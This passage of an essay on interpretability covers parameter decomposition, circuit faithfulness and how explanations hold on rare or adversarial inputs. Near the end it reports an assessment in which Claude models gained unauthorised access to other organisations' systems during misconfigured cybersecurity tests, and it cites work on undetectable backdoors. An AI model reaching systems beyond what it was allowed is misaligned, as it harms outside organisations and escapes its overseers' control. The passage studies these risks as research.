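For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 20 steps of the search, the text the model generated still made some sense. After 160 steps, the search had found a way to remove supposedly unimportant parts that left the model much worse than the uniform one.

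Random tests alone would have missed most of this. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained without the adversarial search could look sound when parts were shrunk at random and still fail when the parts to shrink were chosen deliberately. An Alignment Forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says the search also seemed important for identifying which parts mattered to particular outputs. The post concludes that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods.

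The researchers also used the decomposition to edit the model, a kind of practical test that Shlegeris had recommended. They found a subcomponent that the model used after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would predict "o" next. The edit worked, with some side effects. A conventional method trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. When trained on 947 examples, it had fewer on both. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable case. Still, they changed the model's behaviour predictably by editing its weights directly, which someone with only a lookup table of its outputs could not have done.

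They also call their explanations incomplete. Their diagrams show which subcomponents influence which others, and how strongly, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone.

### Larger models

The first outside test on larger models went badly for VPD. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed one weight matrix from each of three language models. To test each part, another language model was given four passages that activated it and one that activated a different part, and was asked to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

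| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

They also deleted the parts that seemed to affect a chosen feature most and measured how precisely the change was concentrated on that feature. On Qwen-3-8B, with parts found by their own method, these deletions were 6.7 times as precise as deleting random parts. With VPD, they were 0.9 times as precise, so choosing parts by their apparent effect did not help.

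Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they decomposed single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model at once. But scores on the larger models stayed near chance even when Cao and colleagues used a looser definition of when a VPD part is active. The results show at least that VPD doesn't yet transfer easily to models a hundred times the size of the one it was developed on.

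Their own method drops both safeguards against the lookup table. Its parts don't have to add up to the original weights, and it doesn't train them to be harmless when inactive. Instead, the active parts must reproduce the matrix's output on activations from the training text, and the signals that switch them on must also serve as a description of those activations. When Cao and colleagues added VPD's requirements to a closely related method, most of its scores got worse.

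Readable parts and localised edits are valuable, but neither shows that the parts would pass the removal test. A part can be active on a clear theme, such as news organisations, and still come from just one of several possible ways to divide up the same computation. For now, anyone decomposing a large model has to choose between parts that are easier to read and a test that excludes invented parts.

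### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues would like their decomposition to be more robust than it is, but they don't think it should withstand every possible combination of removals, because superposition causes interference. Each mechanism the network isn't using contributes a little, and these contributions normally cancel out.

Suppose that 1,000 unused mechanisms each shift an output, half of them by +0.01 and half by −0.01, so that the shifts cancel. Shrinking each mechanism by a random amount typically moves the output by about 0.09, but removing exactly the 500 negative ones moves it by 5. An explanation that ignored all 1,000 would be good for most purposes, yet a test that allowed any combination of them to be removed would reject it.

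To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same settings for every passage in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so it can't adjust them to the interference on one passage. They want it to find systematic faults, such as a supposedly inactive part that many inputs need. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, will apply the same change to every input, and needs to know that the model will still behave normally on other subjects.

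The search reached the divergence of 40.2 under this restriction, so that divergence is hard to dismiss as harmless interference. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible, but say they don't know how much people need to combine explanations safely. They suggest deciding this by asking which removals someone might actually make and for which inputs they would care about the result.

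They accept that the ignored circuits contribute slightly to the output, so a description without them isn't completely faithful. But the omission matters only in what they call "exponentially rare edge cases", and the shorter description keeps its predictive power "for almost all cases we might care about".

This is close to a defence of the sufficiency claim, and a reasonable one for someone who wants to understand or edit a model's ordinary behaviour. It depends on the bad combinations being rare, which is true if people choose removals without trying to cause trouble. It is weaker when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker can search for one on which the small contributions add up, much as VPD searches for removals. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument is mainly about removals, so it doesn't settle how rare such inputs are or how easily someone could find them.

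### What the remainder can hide

VPD's adversary chooses which parts to remove, but the inputs are passages sampled from the training text. If the network doesn't use a certain mechanism on any of these passages, removing that mechanism changes nothing, which gives the search no basis for keeping it or taking it out. The decomposition can therefore pass every test with the mechanism left in the remainder.

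The penalty on the remainder's size doesn't solve this. It pushes weights from the remainder into subcomponents, but a subcomponent that no sampled input needs will still have an importance of zero. For example, the toy network whose inputs in D are always two equal numbers might have weights (1, 0), so that it uses only the first number. One decomposition has a single part, (1, 0), which every input needs. Another has (0.5, 0.5), which every input needs, and (0.5, −0.5), which no input needs. Both add up to the real weights with nothing in the remainder, both use one part at a time, and both give the same outputs on D however much of the unneeded parts is removed. Nothing in VPD therefore favors the first, although the second wrongly suggests that the network averages its inputs.

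On the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1, but the second explanation predicts 0.5. The missing 0.5 comes from the part that looked useless. In the language model, about 29,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents are not alive. Many of them may contain nothing of interest, but we can't conclude that from their low importance on the Pile.

Mechanisms that D uses very rarely are a less clear case. VPD can give a subcomponent an importance of 1 on a rare input with almost no penalty, but only if training samples that input. Even then, a subcomponent that the model needs at only one token position in 10 million would have an average importance one tenth of the threshold for counting it as alive.

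In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a 12-layer language model using a deliberately narrow D. It contained only two prompts, the beginnings of common lines of Python code: "import numpy as", which the model completes with "np", and "import pandas as", which it completes with "pd". The resulting parts reproduced both completions correctly, but removing any of them badly damaged the model's predictions on other text. The two prompts constrained the parts only along the directions that their activations covered. In all other directions the parts could take arbitrary values, which were harmless on these prompts but not on other inputs.

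Their remedy, targeted parameter decomposition, uses a second stream of ordinary text. On the two prompts, the subcomponents have to produce the output alone, because the search can remove the remainder. On the ordinary text, the remainder stays in place and handles everything the prompts don't use. The subcomponents still have to work with it there, which discourages interference.

This gave 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered only for "np" or only for "pd". Removing these erased the completions and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped what two pairs of subcomponents output, and the model imported numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". The subcomponents were not trained for this swap, so its success is good evidence that they correspond to something real in the model.

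The comparison supports the claim that an explanation of two prompts can legitimately leave out everything those prompts don't need. It counts against the claim that such an explanation is sufficient for editing the model safely, because the researchers needed information from outside the two prompts to do that. The second stream supplied this information only for the kinds of text it contained, so the edit's effect on unusual inputs remains uncertain.

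A larger example shows how much a remainder can contain. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model using only CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. They obtained 1,638 subcomponents with about 7 per cent of the computation that the full decomposition had required. A model made of these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was 2 or more, and on English text the model tended to repeat "the". Almost everything the original model had learned about English was in the remainder, by design. Even an excellent explanation of the CSS subcomponents would therefore leave out most of what the model can do.

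With a narrow D, the method may also combine two mechanisms in the same matrix into one part if they are always active together on the target inputs, even if they are separate elsewhere. Vigouroux and Sharkey found only 77 subcomponents for the two import prompts in the four-layer model, although the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Wider data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* noted that VPD would have trouble separating circuits that are active at every position of every text, or always active at the same times.

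The remainder can even contain a mechanism that is active on D. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number in two places, either of which was enough to produce the right answer. Since the method searches for the fewest parts that reproduce the output, it left many of the duplicate parts in the remainder. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, but not in the one for the two import prompts.

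Removing either copy makes no difference as long as the other is present, as with the pairs of parts in the circuit that Hadad and colleagues studied. An explanation that mentions only one copy can predict the network's answers on D correctly. But someone who used it to erase an ability would remove that copy and find that the network could still do the task.

Keeping the remainder lets us check whether an explanation covers a new input, which a pruned network would not allow. We can run the model on that input with and without the remainder and the unused subcomponents. If the output changes, it depends on something the explanation left out. The check requires having the input, though, and it doesn't reveal what the missing mechanism does.

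## Whether explanations hold on inputs they were not built from

People often want to know what a network will do with inputs they don't have yet. They then have to assume that an explanation made on D also holds for inputs outside D. Under Premise 4, D need not contain every input that matters.

An explanation built from inputs in D might also hold on other inputs, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. If the explanation correctly describes how those weights produce the output on D, the mechanism it describes is still there when the input changes.

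Parts of the network that were inactive on the input distribution D may become active on other inputs, as anti-lock brakes do on ice, and add to the mechanism the explanation describes or override it. D may also not determine which mechanism the network uses, for example when the hypotheses "odd" and "greater than 3" give the same answer on every input in D.

Researchers have tested whether explanations hold on new inputs in two ways. Some use an explanation to predict how the full network will behave on a new kind of input, then check the prediction. Others disable everything outside a circuit and measure how closely the circuit alone matches the full network on new inputs. The two tests lead to different conclusions about the best-known circuit in the field.

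### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Given a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the model nearly always assigns a higher probability to "Anna" than to "Tom". The paper traces this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "Tom", and a third group copies the name that still receives attention.

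On sequences of random tokens, the heads that detect repeated names still attended to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token. This is modest evidence that the explanations of some of these heads hold outside the input distribution D, since random tokens look nothing like the sentences in D.

If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Anna had a good day" before the last one. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent of the originals. In a control, the extra sentence mentioned Tom instead, and the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough by itself to cause the errors.

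Wang and colleagues caution that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also saw some of the heads attend to the second "Anna", which never happens on D, so their account doesn't fully explain the new errors. The account correctly predicted that errors would become more common, but it doesn't explain why the model is still right on more than three-quarters of the prompts.

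Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a more precise prediction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which made the circuits about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models. One task was to end a flat list with one closing bracket and a list inside another list with two.

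In the circuit they found, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting brackets exactly, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If many more items follow the same two brackets, for a total of 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model treats the list as flat.

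This suggests two ways to cause a mistake:

- Put unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list, which should raise the average and produce a second closing bracket.
- Make a nested list very long, which should lower the average and produce only one.

Both worked. The errors on long lists closely followed the strength of the averaged signal and occurred in the intact model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

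This is the best evidence that an explanation can hold on inputs it was not built from. The explanation correctly predicted where the model would fail, in which direction, and how the failure would depend on length. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, so their success doesn't tell us how often such predictions are correct. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect to train a leading model this way.

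### Moving a circuit to new inputs

Circuits for copying a sequence carry over well to inputs they were not built from. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a language model receives a run of tokens such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and has to predict D. The paper divides tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training text, and extracts 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

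They then tested circuits from each band on the others. In the four larger models, circuits built from rarer tokens gave the right answer on about 92 to 97 per cent of prompts made of more common tokens. Circuits built from more common tokens gave the right answer on 72 to 92 per cent of prompts made of rarer tokens, and the largest model scored lowest. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to size, because the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common tokens. Connections found in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands, by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band.

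The circuits looked different mostly because the extraction method is noisy. For the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6 per cent. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Using the same procedure, they correctly found that these networks used different parts for the two rules.

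Other tasks give worse results. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They used three models with up to 8 billion weights. For each variant, they built a circuit from 600 prompts, then tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than one built on the new variant, and the gap was too large to be explained by sampling noise.

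| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Copying again transferred every time, perhaps because one simple rule works for any tokens. The boxes task suggests that a circuit can fail even when the inputs change so little that most people would call the task the same. Its prompts list which object is in which box and then ask about one object. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit built from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means the circuit did as well as the full model, and 0 means it did no better than an empty circuit.

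The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may only overlap, and some of the shortfalls may be small. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence that the model used different mechanisms for the same task.

A high score on D doesn't show whether a circuit contains one mechanism or several. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with box prompts and extracted one circuit from the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as circuits built for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither worked on the other task. The mixed circuit contained connections from both. Someone who saw only its scores wouldn't know that it contained two mechanisms, and so couldn't tell which one would handle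 a new input.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with simplified models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 kinds of brackets nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the directions in which its queries and keys varied most on 1,000 training strings.

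The simplified network, with as few as four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions often differed from it. A researcher who studied the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The strongest directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. These facts are enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones depend on finer distinctions that account for less of the variation. Keeping only the strongest directions therefore risks losing those distinctions, and removing nearly flat directions carries the same risk.

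A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its best match, a change that doesn't depend on any data. The simplified network matched the original in every test except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75 per cent.

The gap also appeared in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the next character belonged to a name used earlier in the code. But they did not match noticeably less well on more deeply nested Java.

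### When a circuit does better than the network

Certified circuits seem to carry over very well to unfamiliar pictures. The method in *Certified Circuits* starts with examples of one concept, such as photographs of crocodiles. For image classifiers, it deletes each example with 60 per cent probability, runs an ordinary discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. By default, it keeps only the parts that the discovery method chooses more than 95 per cent of the time.

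This guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the choice of those parts would stay the same if up to a certain number of examples were added, removed or replaced. That number is log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log *p*, rounded down, where *p* is the chance of deleting an example and τ is the required share of runs. With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 the formula gives about 1.17, so the guarantee covers one such edit. Larger datasets allow settings that cover up to 59 edits. The guarantee applies only to which parts are in the circuit, not to what the circuit will do with a new picture.

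The evidence for new pictures comes from experiments. The researchers built circuits for 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and tested them on four collections of a different kind. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-101, an image classifier.

| Test pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% |
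| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits are almost as accurate on harder pictures, but the network they are supposed to explain gets much worse. On ImageNet-A, the circuits are right 94 per cent of the time and the network 7 per cent. The circuits and the network can therefore agree on the right answer for at most 7 per cent of the pictures and on a wrong answer for at most 6 per cent, so anyone who used the circuits to predict the network's answers would be wrong at least 87 per cent of the time.

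The accuracy figures are also easier to achieve than they look, because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100 per cent.

The results suggest that the network contains parts that respond to crocodiles in many kinds of pictures. If so, other parts must outweigh them on ImageNet-A, and the circuits leave those other parts out. Images of what the discarded neurons respond to are consistent with this. For digital watches, many of those neurons responded to hands and wrists.

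The language results fit the model's behaviour better. On shifted prompts that ask GPT-2 small for a later year than the one given, the certified circuit and the full model were both always right. But on a harder version of the indirect-object task, the circuit was right 91 per cent of the time and the model 79 per cent, so they disagreed on at least 12 per cent of the prompts.

### Failures that an average hides

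Like behavioural loss, a circuit's average score can hide failures on rare inputs in D, and those inputs may be common elsewhere.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made an early search for such inputs. For each of three published circuits, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's.

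| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Describing a Python function's parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Naming a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The prompts on which the indirect-object circuit did worst were ordinary sentences, often about someone giving a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. The dataset had only eight objects, so the circuit might also do poorly on others. The circuit for predicting years did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's.

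Some of this divergence probably comes from using a harsher test. In the original dataset for the indirect-object task, the replacement activations came from prompts with the same object and place but different names. Here the object and place could also differ, and the average divergence was already large.

Prompts that the model gets wrong are another rare kind of input. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 indirect-object prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. They checked whether circuits gave the same name as the model. When average activations replaced the parts of the model outside the circuit, four circuits matched the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong.

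The original 26-head circuit matched 99.5 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 15.2 per cent of its errors, so it usually doesn't reproduce the mistakes that someone might want to explain. Because errors are rare on D, it still agreed with the model about 99 per cent of the time. If the model got half the prompts wrong, the same rates would give about 57 per cent agreement, compared with 50 per cent for choosing between the two names at random.

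Rarity doesn't fully explain this gap, which also appeared on a set of multiple-choice science questions where the model was wrong on 38 per cent of the examples used to build the circuit. A circuit with 1 per cent of the connections matched 80.3 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Many errors are also close calls, which a small disturbance could reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several tests but remained for every indirect-object circuit.

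### What a mismatch means

When a circuit and a network give different outputs on a new input, the explanation may describe the wrong mechanism, or it may describe the right one but omit others that contribute. The explanation may also be fine and the score misleading.

The indirect-object errors are a good example of other mechanisms acting alongside the original one. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted attention heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes, and added 63 pairs of a head and a sentence position. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. With comparable random additions, the circuit typically reproduced 29 per cent of the errors.

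The researchers then traced how the 137 newly reproduced errors arose. Once the other heads were added, the heads in the original circuit that steer attention away from the repeated name sent different signals. When the researchers put only those signals into the original circuit, it predicted the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The change often came from the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack", the expanded circuit predicted the right name again on 107 prompts.

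So the original heads copy names roughly as Wang and colleagues described, but the object being given can influence which name they copy. This fits the earlier problems with kisses and necklaces. It also explains how the circuit could predict a new kind of error yet fail to reproduce most existing errors.

Wrong mechanisms are harder to rule out, because many explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to enumerate its circuits. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. These had an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to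 match an algorithm exactly to the network's activations, including some for each of the two.

Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, although each fits the data. The tests used inputs close to 0 or 1, so they don't determine which explanation would be right about an input such as (3, 0). Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough. That is sensible on D but less helpful outside D, where the explanations that passed the tests may make different predictions.

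Real models may allow fewer valid explanations than this toy network, and networks trained on up to four tasks at once did have fewer. But as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

Faithfulness scores can also be misleading. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that a circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers replace the parts of the model outside the circuit. To test whether this can make a worse circuit look better, Geng, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method in pretrained language models (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026). In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

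They blame the replacement activations, which change the conditions in which the remaining parts operate. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score persistently misranked and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking for 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones.

This is good evidence that a low score doesn't always mean a bad explanation, but the practical effect was often small. When the replacements came from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuits were only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse on average. Geng and colleagues also replaced the outside signals when they measured behaviour on new prompts, so that measurement may be distorted in the same way.

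The scoring rule can matter far more than that. In the sequence-copying experiments, the researchers scored circuits under two rules. One kept only the connections the discovery method chose, and the other kept every connection that leaves a chosen part. The second rule raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit could seem to transfer perfectly under this rule because of connections that aren't in the explanation.

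### A fair test of extrapolation

In a fair test, researchers would first write down what kinds of new input their explanation is meant to cover and how it implies the network will behave on them, including where the network should fail. Otherwise they can reinterpret the explanation after seeing the results, and almost any result will seem to fit. The new inputs should include some on which rival explanations disagree, as "odd" and "greater than 3" do about a 4.

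The researchers would then compare the prediction with what the unaltered network does on each input. Comparing it with the correct answer isn't enough, because a circuit can be right where the network is wrong, as on ImageNet-A. Average agreement can also mislead because the network's mistakes are usually rare, so the researchers should report agreement on those mistakes separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

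The test also needs controls. Wang and colleagues included a similar change to the prompt that their explanation implied would be harmless, and it was. It would also help to have people who haven't seen the explanation make the same predictions. If they do equally well, the explanation hasn't added much. This control matters because Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found their prompts without the circuit.

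If researchers run the circuit itself on new inputs, they should also build a second circuit from those inputs and score both the same way, as Rai and colleagues did. If both score low, that suggests a problem with the test or the size of the circuits. If only the first scores low, it probably doesn't hold on the new inputs. Repeating the comparison with a different kind of replacement activation would strengthen that conclusion. Restoring omitted parts could then show whether the first circuit was wrong or incomplete.

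Gao and colleagues come closest to this standard with their bracket experiment. They used the mechanism to predict specific failures, checked the long-list failure in the whole model, and found the same failure in ordinary models. But they still had to think of testing comments and long lists. An explanation that holds on those inputs may still miss a mechanism that only other kinds of input activate.

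## What unseen, rare and adversarial inputs require

Gao and colleagues had to think of each new kind of input before they could test it. In its stronger form, premise 4 would make such foresight unnecessary, because it holds that a distribution someone can state already covers the inputs that matter. Which inputs matter depends on what people want to know. Take a language model that answers questions for a bank's customers, with last year's questions as D. Someone might want an explanation of it to hold for any of these:

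- new samples from D, such as next week's questions, if customers go on asking the same kinds of thing
- a foreseeable shift, such as the questions that will arrive when the bank starts promoting mortgages
- rare inputs within D, such as a kind of question that makes up one in a million
- inputs chosen by an adversary, such as messages from someone trying to get another customer's details

An explanation relative to D is quite useful for new samples from D but of very little use against an adversary, mostly because an adversary can make some inputs much more likely than they were under D.

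### New samples and foreseeable shifts

Suppose researchers use an explanation to predict the model's answers, and its predictions are wrong on 0.1 per cent of D. The error rate will be about the same on new samples from D. The researchers have to measure it on inputs they didn't use to build the explanation, and a small test leaves some doubt. If 10 predictions out of 10,000 are wrong, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.18 per cent.

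A shift changes how common each input is. Let P(*x*) be the probability of input *x* under D, and Q(*x*) its probability after the shift. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the explanation is wrong about *x* and 0 if it is right. The error rate is the sum of P(*x*)*e*(*x*) over all inputs before the shift, and the sum of Q(*x*)*e*(*x*) afterwards. If no input becomes more than M times as likely, then Q(*x*) is at most M × P(*x*) for every *x*, and adding up gives

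new error rate ≤ M × old error rate

If the old error rate is 0.001 and M is 10, the new rate is at most 0.01. The same reasoning gave the limit on the accuracy that Gross and colleagues proved for their small transformers. It applies to any nonnegative measure of error, including KL divergence, and to the rate at which the network itself misbehaves.

The old error rate and M can't give a tighter limit by themselves. If the explanation is wrong about exactly one kind of question, which makes up 0.1 per cent of D, and that kind becomes ten times as common, the error rate rises to 0.01. If other questions become more common and that kind becomes rarer, the error rate falls. So knowing where an explanation fails can be more useful than reducing its average error. For instance, someone who knows that Gross and colleagues' explanation is unreliable only for small numbers needs to ask only whether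 small numbers will become more common.

M is easy to work out when a shift changes only the mix of topics. If mortgages go from 2 to 20 per cent of the bank's questions, and the questions on each topic stay as they were, M is 10. M can be much larger when the wording changes too. If each token can become up to 10 per cent likelier, given the tokens before it, a text of 100 tokens can become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. An error rate can't exceed 1, so for an explanation with an error rate of 0.001, the bound guarantees nothing once M reaches 1,000, which can happen with a text of only 73 tokens. The real error rate may hardly rise, but the bound no longer rules out a much higher one.

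If an input has probability zero under D, no finite M covers it, and accuracy on D implies nothing about it. The two-weight network could output 0.5 or 100.5 on the input (1, 0) and still behave the same on D. Even a small share of such inputs can raise the overall error rate well above the bound. If 2 per cent of the bank's new questions are of a kind absent from D, and the bound of 0.01 applies to the rest, the overall error rate could be as high as 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3 per cent.

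Still, people who foresee a shift can often collect examples of it and add them to D. Xu and colleagues' pruned model kept far more of its programming ability when they widened the calibration data in this way. For foreseeable shifts, then, premise 4 is reasonable as long as people test the explanation again on the wider D and rebuild it if necessary.

### Rare inputs within D

The same bound applies to rare inputs. If a group of inputs makes up a share *p* of D, restricting D to that group makes each member 1/*p* times as likely, so M is 1/*p*. An explanation with an error rate of 0.001 on D can be wrong about at most 1 per cent of a group that makes up a tenth of D, but it can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up a thousandth of D or less.

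Testing the network directly runs into the same difficulty. Suppose researchers draw a million independent samples from D and the network misbehaves on none of them. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*) raised to the power of a million, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in a million. So the researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in a million, which could still mean about 3,000 failures over a billion uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, they would need about 3 billion samples without a failure.

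Three thousand failures in a billion answers might be acceptable if the answers are only clumsy, but not if they leak customers' details. The calculation also assumes that the researchers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6 in a million.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as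 serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times as high. Each rate is correct for its own transcripts, but someone who knew only the first would badly underestimate the risk of running another test of the kind that went wrong.

An explanation could in principle improve on counting failures in samples by showing that the network has no mechanism that could produce a certain failure. But the usual checks of an explanation average over D, so a mechanism that operates on one in a million inputs would barely affect their results. Estimating the probability of rare events from the network's structure would avoid the need for billions of samples, but the estimate would still be relative to D.

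### Inputs that an adversary chooses

An attacker who can make repeated attempts can make rare failures common. Suppose the attacker draws N inputs from D, tries them all, and uses the one that works best. The chance that a particular input is among the N is at most N times its probability under D, so M is at most N. If the error rate is 0.001, an attacker with ten tries has about a 1 per cent chance of finding an input on which the explanation is wrong. With 1,000 tries, the chance is about 63 per cent.

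The million clean samples offer much less assurance against an attacker, because they leave open a failure rate of 3 in a million. At that rate, an attacker who made another million random tries would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. Attackers can also find failures much sooner, including on inputs that D never produces, by searching with gradients or trying what worked on another model.

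A guarantee against an attacker with unlimited tries has to hold in the worst case. Bounding the error on every input in a set is equivalent to bounding the average error by the same value under every distribution over that set. If no input's error exceeds the bound, no average can. Conversely, a bound on every average also covers each single input, because one of the distributions always produces that input and its average is the error there.

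A worst-case claim still requires specifying a set of inputs, but not their probabilities. Hadad and colleagues, for example, give worst-case guarantees for small regions around sampled images. For a large language model, the set would have to include nearly every text that an attacker could send, and nobody has a readable explanation that is guaranteed to hold over such a set.

An explanation relative to D can still help to find attacks, as Gao and colleagues' bracket experiment showed. But finding one weakness doesn't rule out others. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a certain class of networks, whoever trains the network can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, even with full access to the weights.

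### Why D is hard to state for current models

All of these calculations assume that someone can specify D. For a model that acts as an agent, carrying out tasks in many steps, specifying D is difficult even without an adversary. Each action changes what the model sees next, so the input distribution depends partly on the model. Editing the model's weights can change that distribution, but the explanation that guided the edit was relative to the old one.

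People can also be wrong about which distribution they are sampling. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, so a sample that everyone thought contained only simulated attacks included real ones.

#### Hidden triggers

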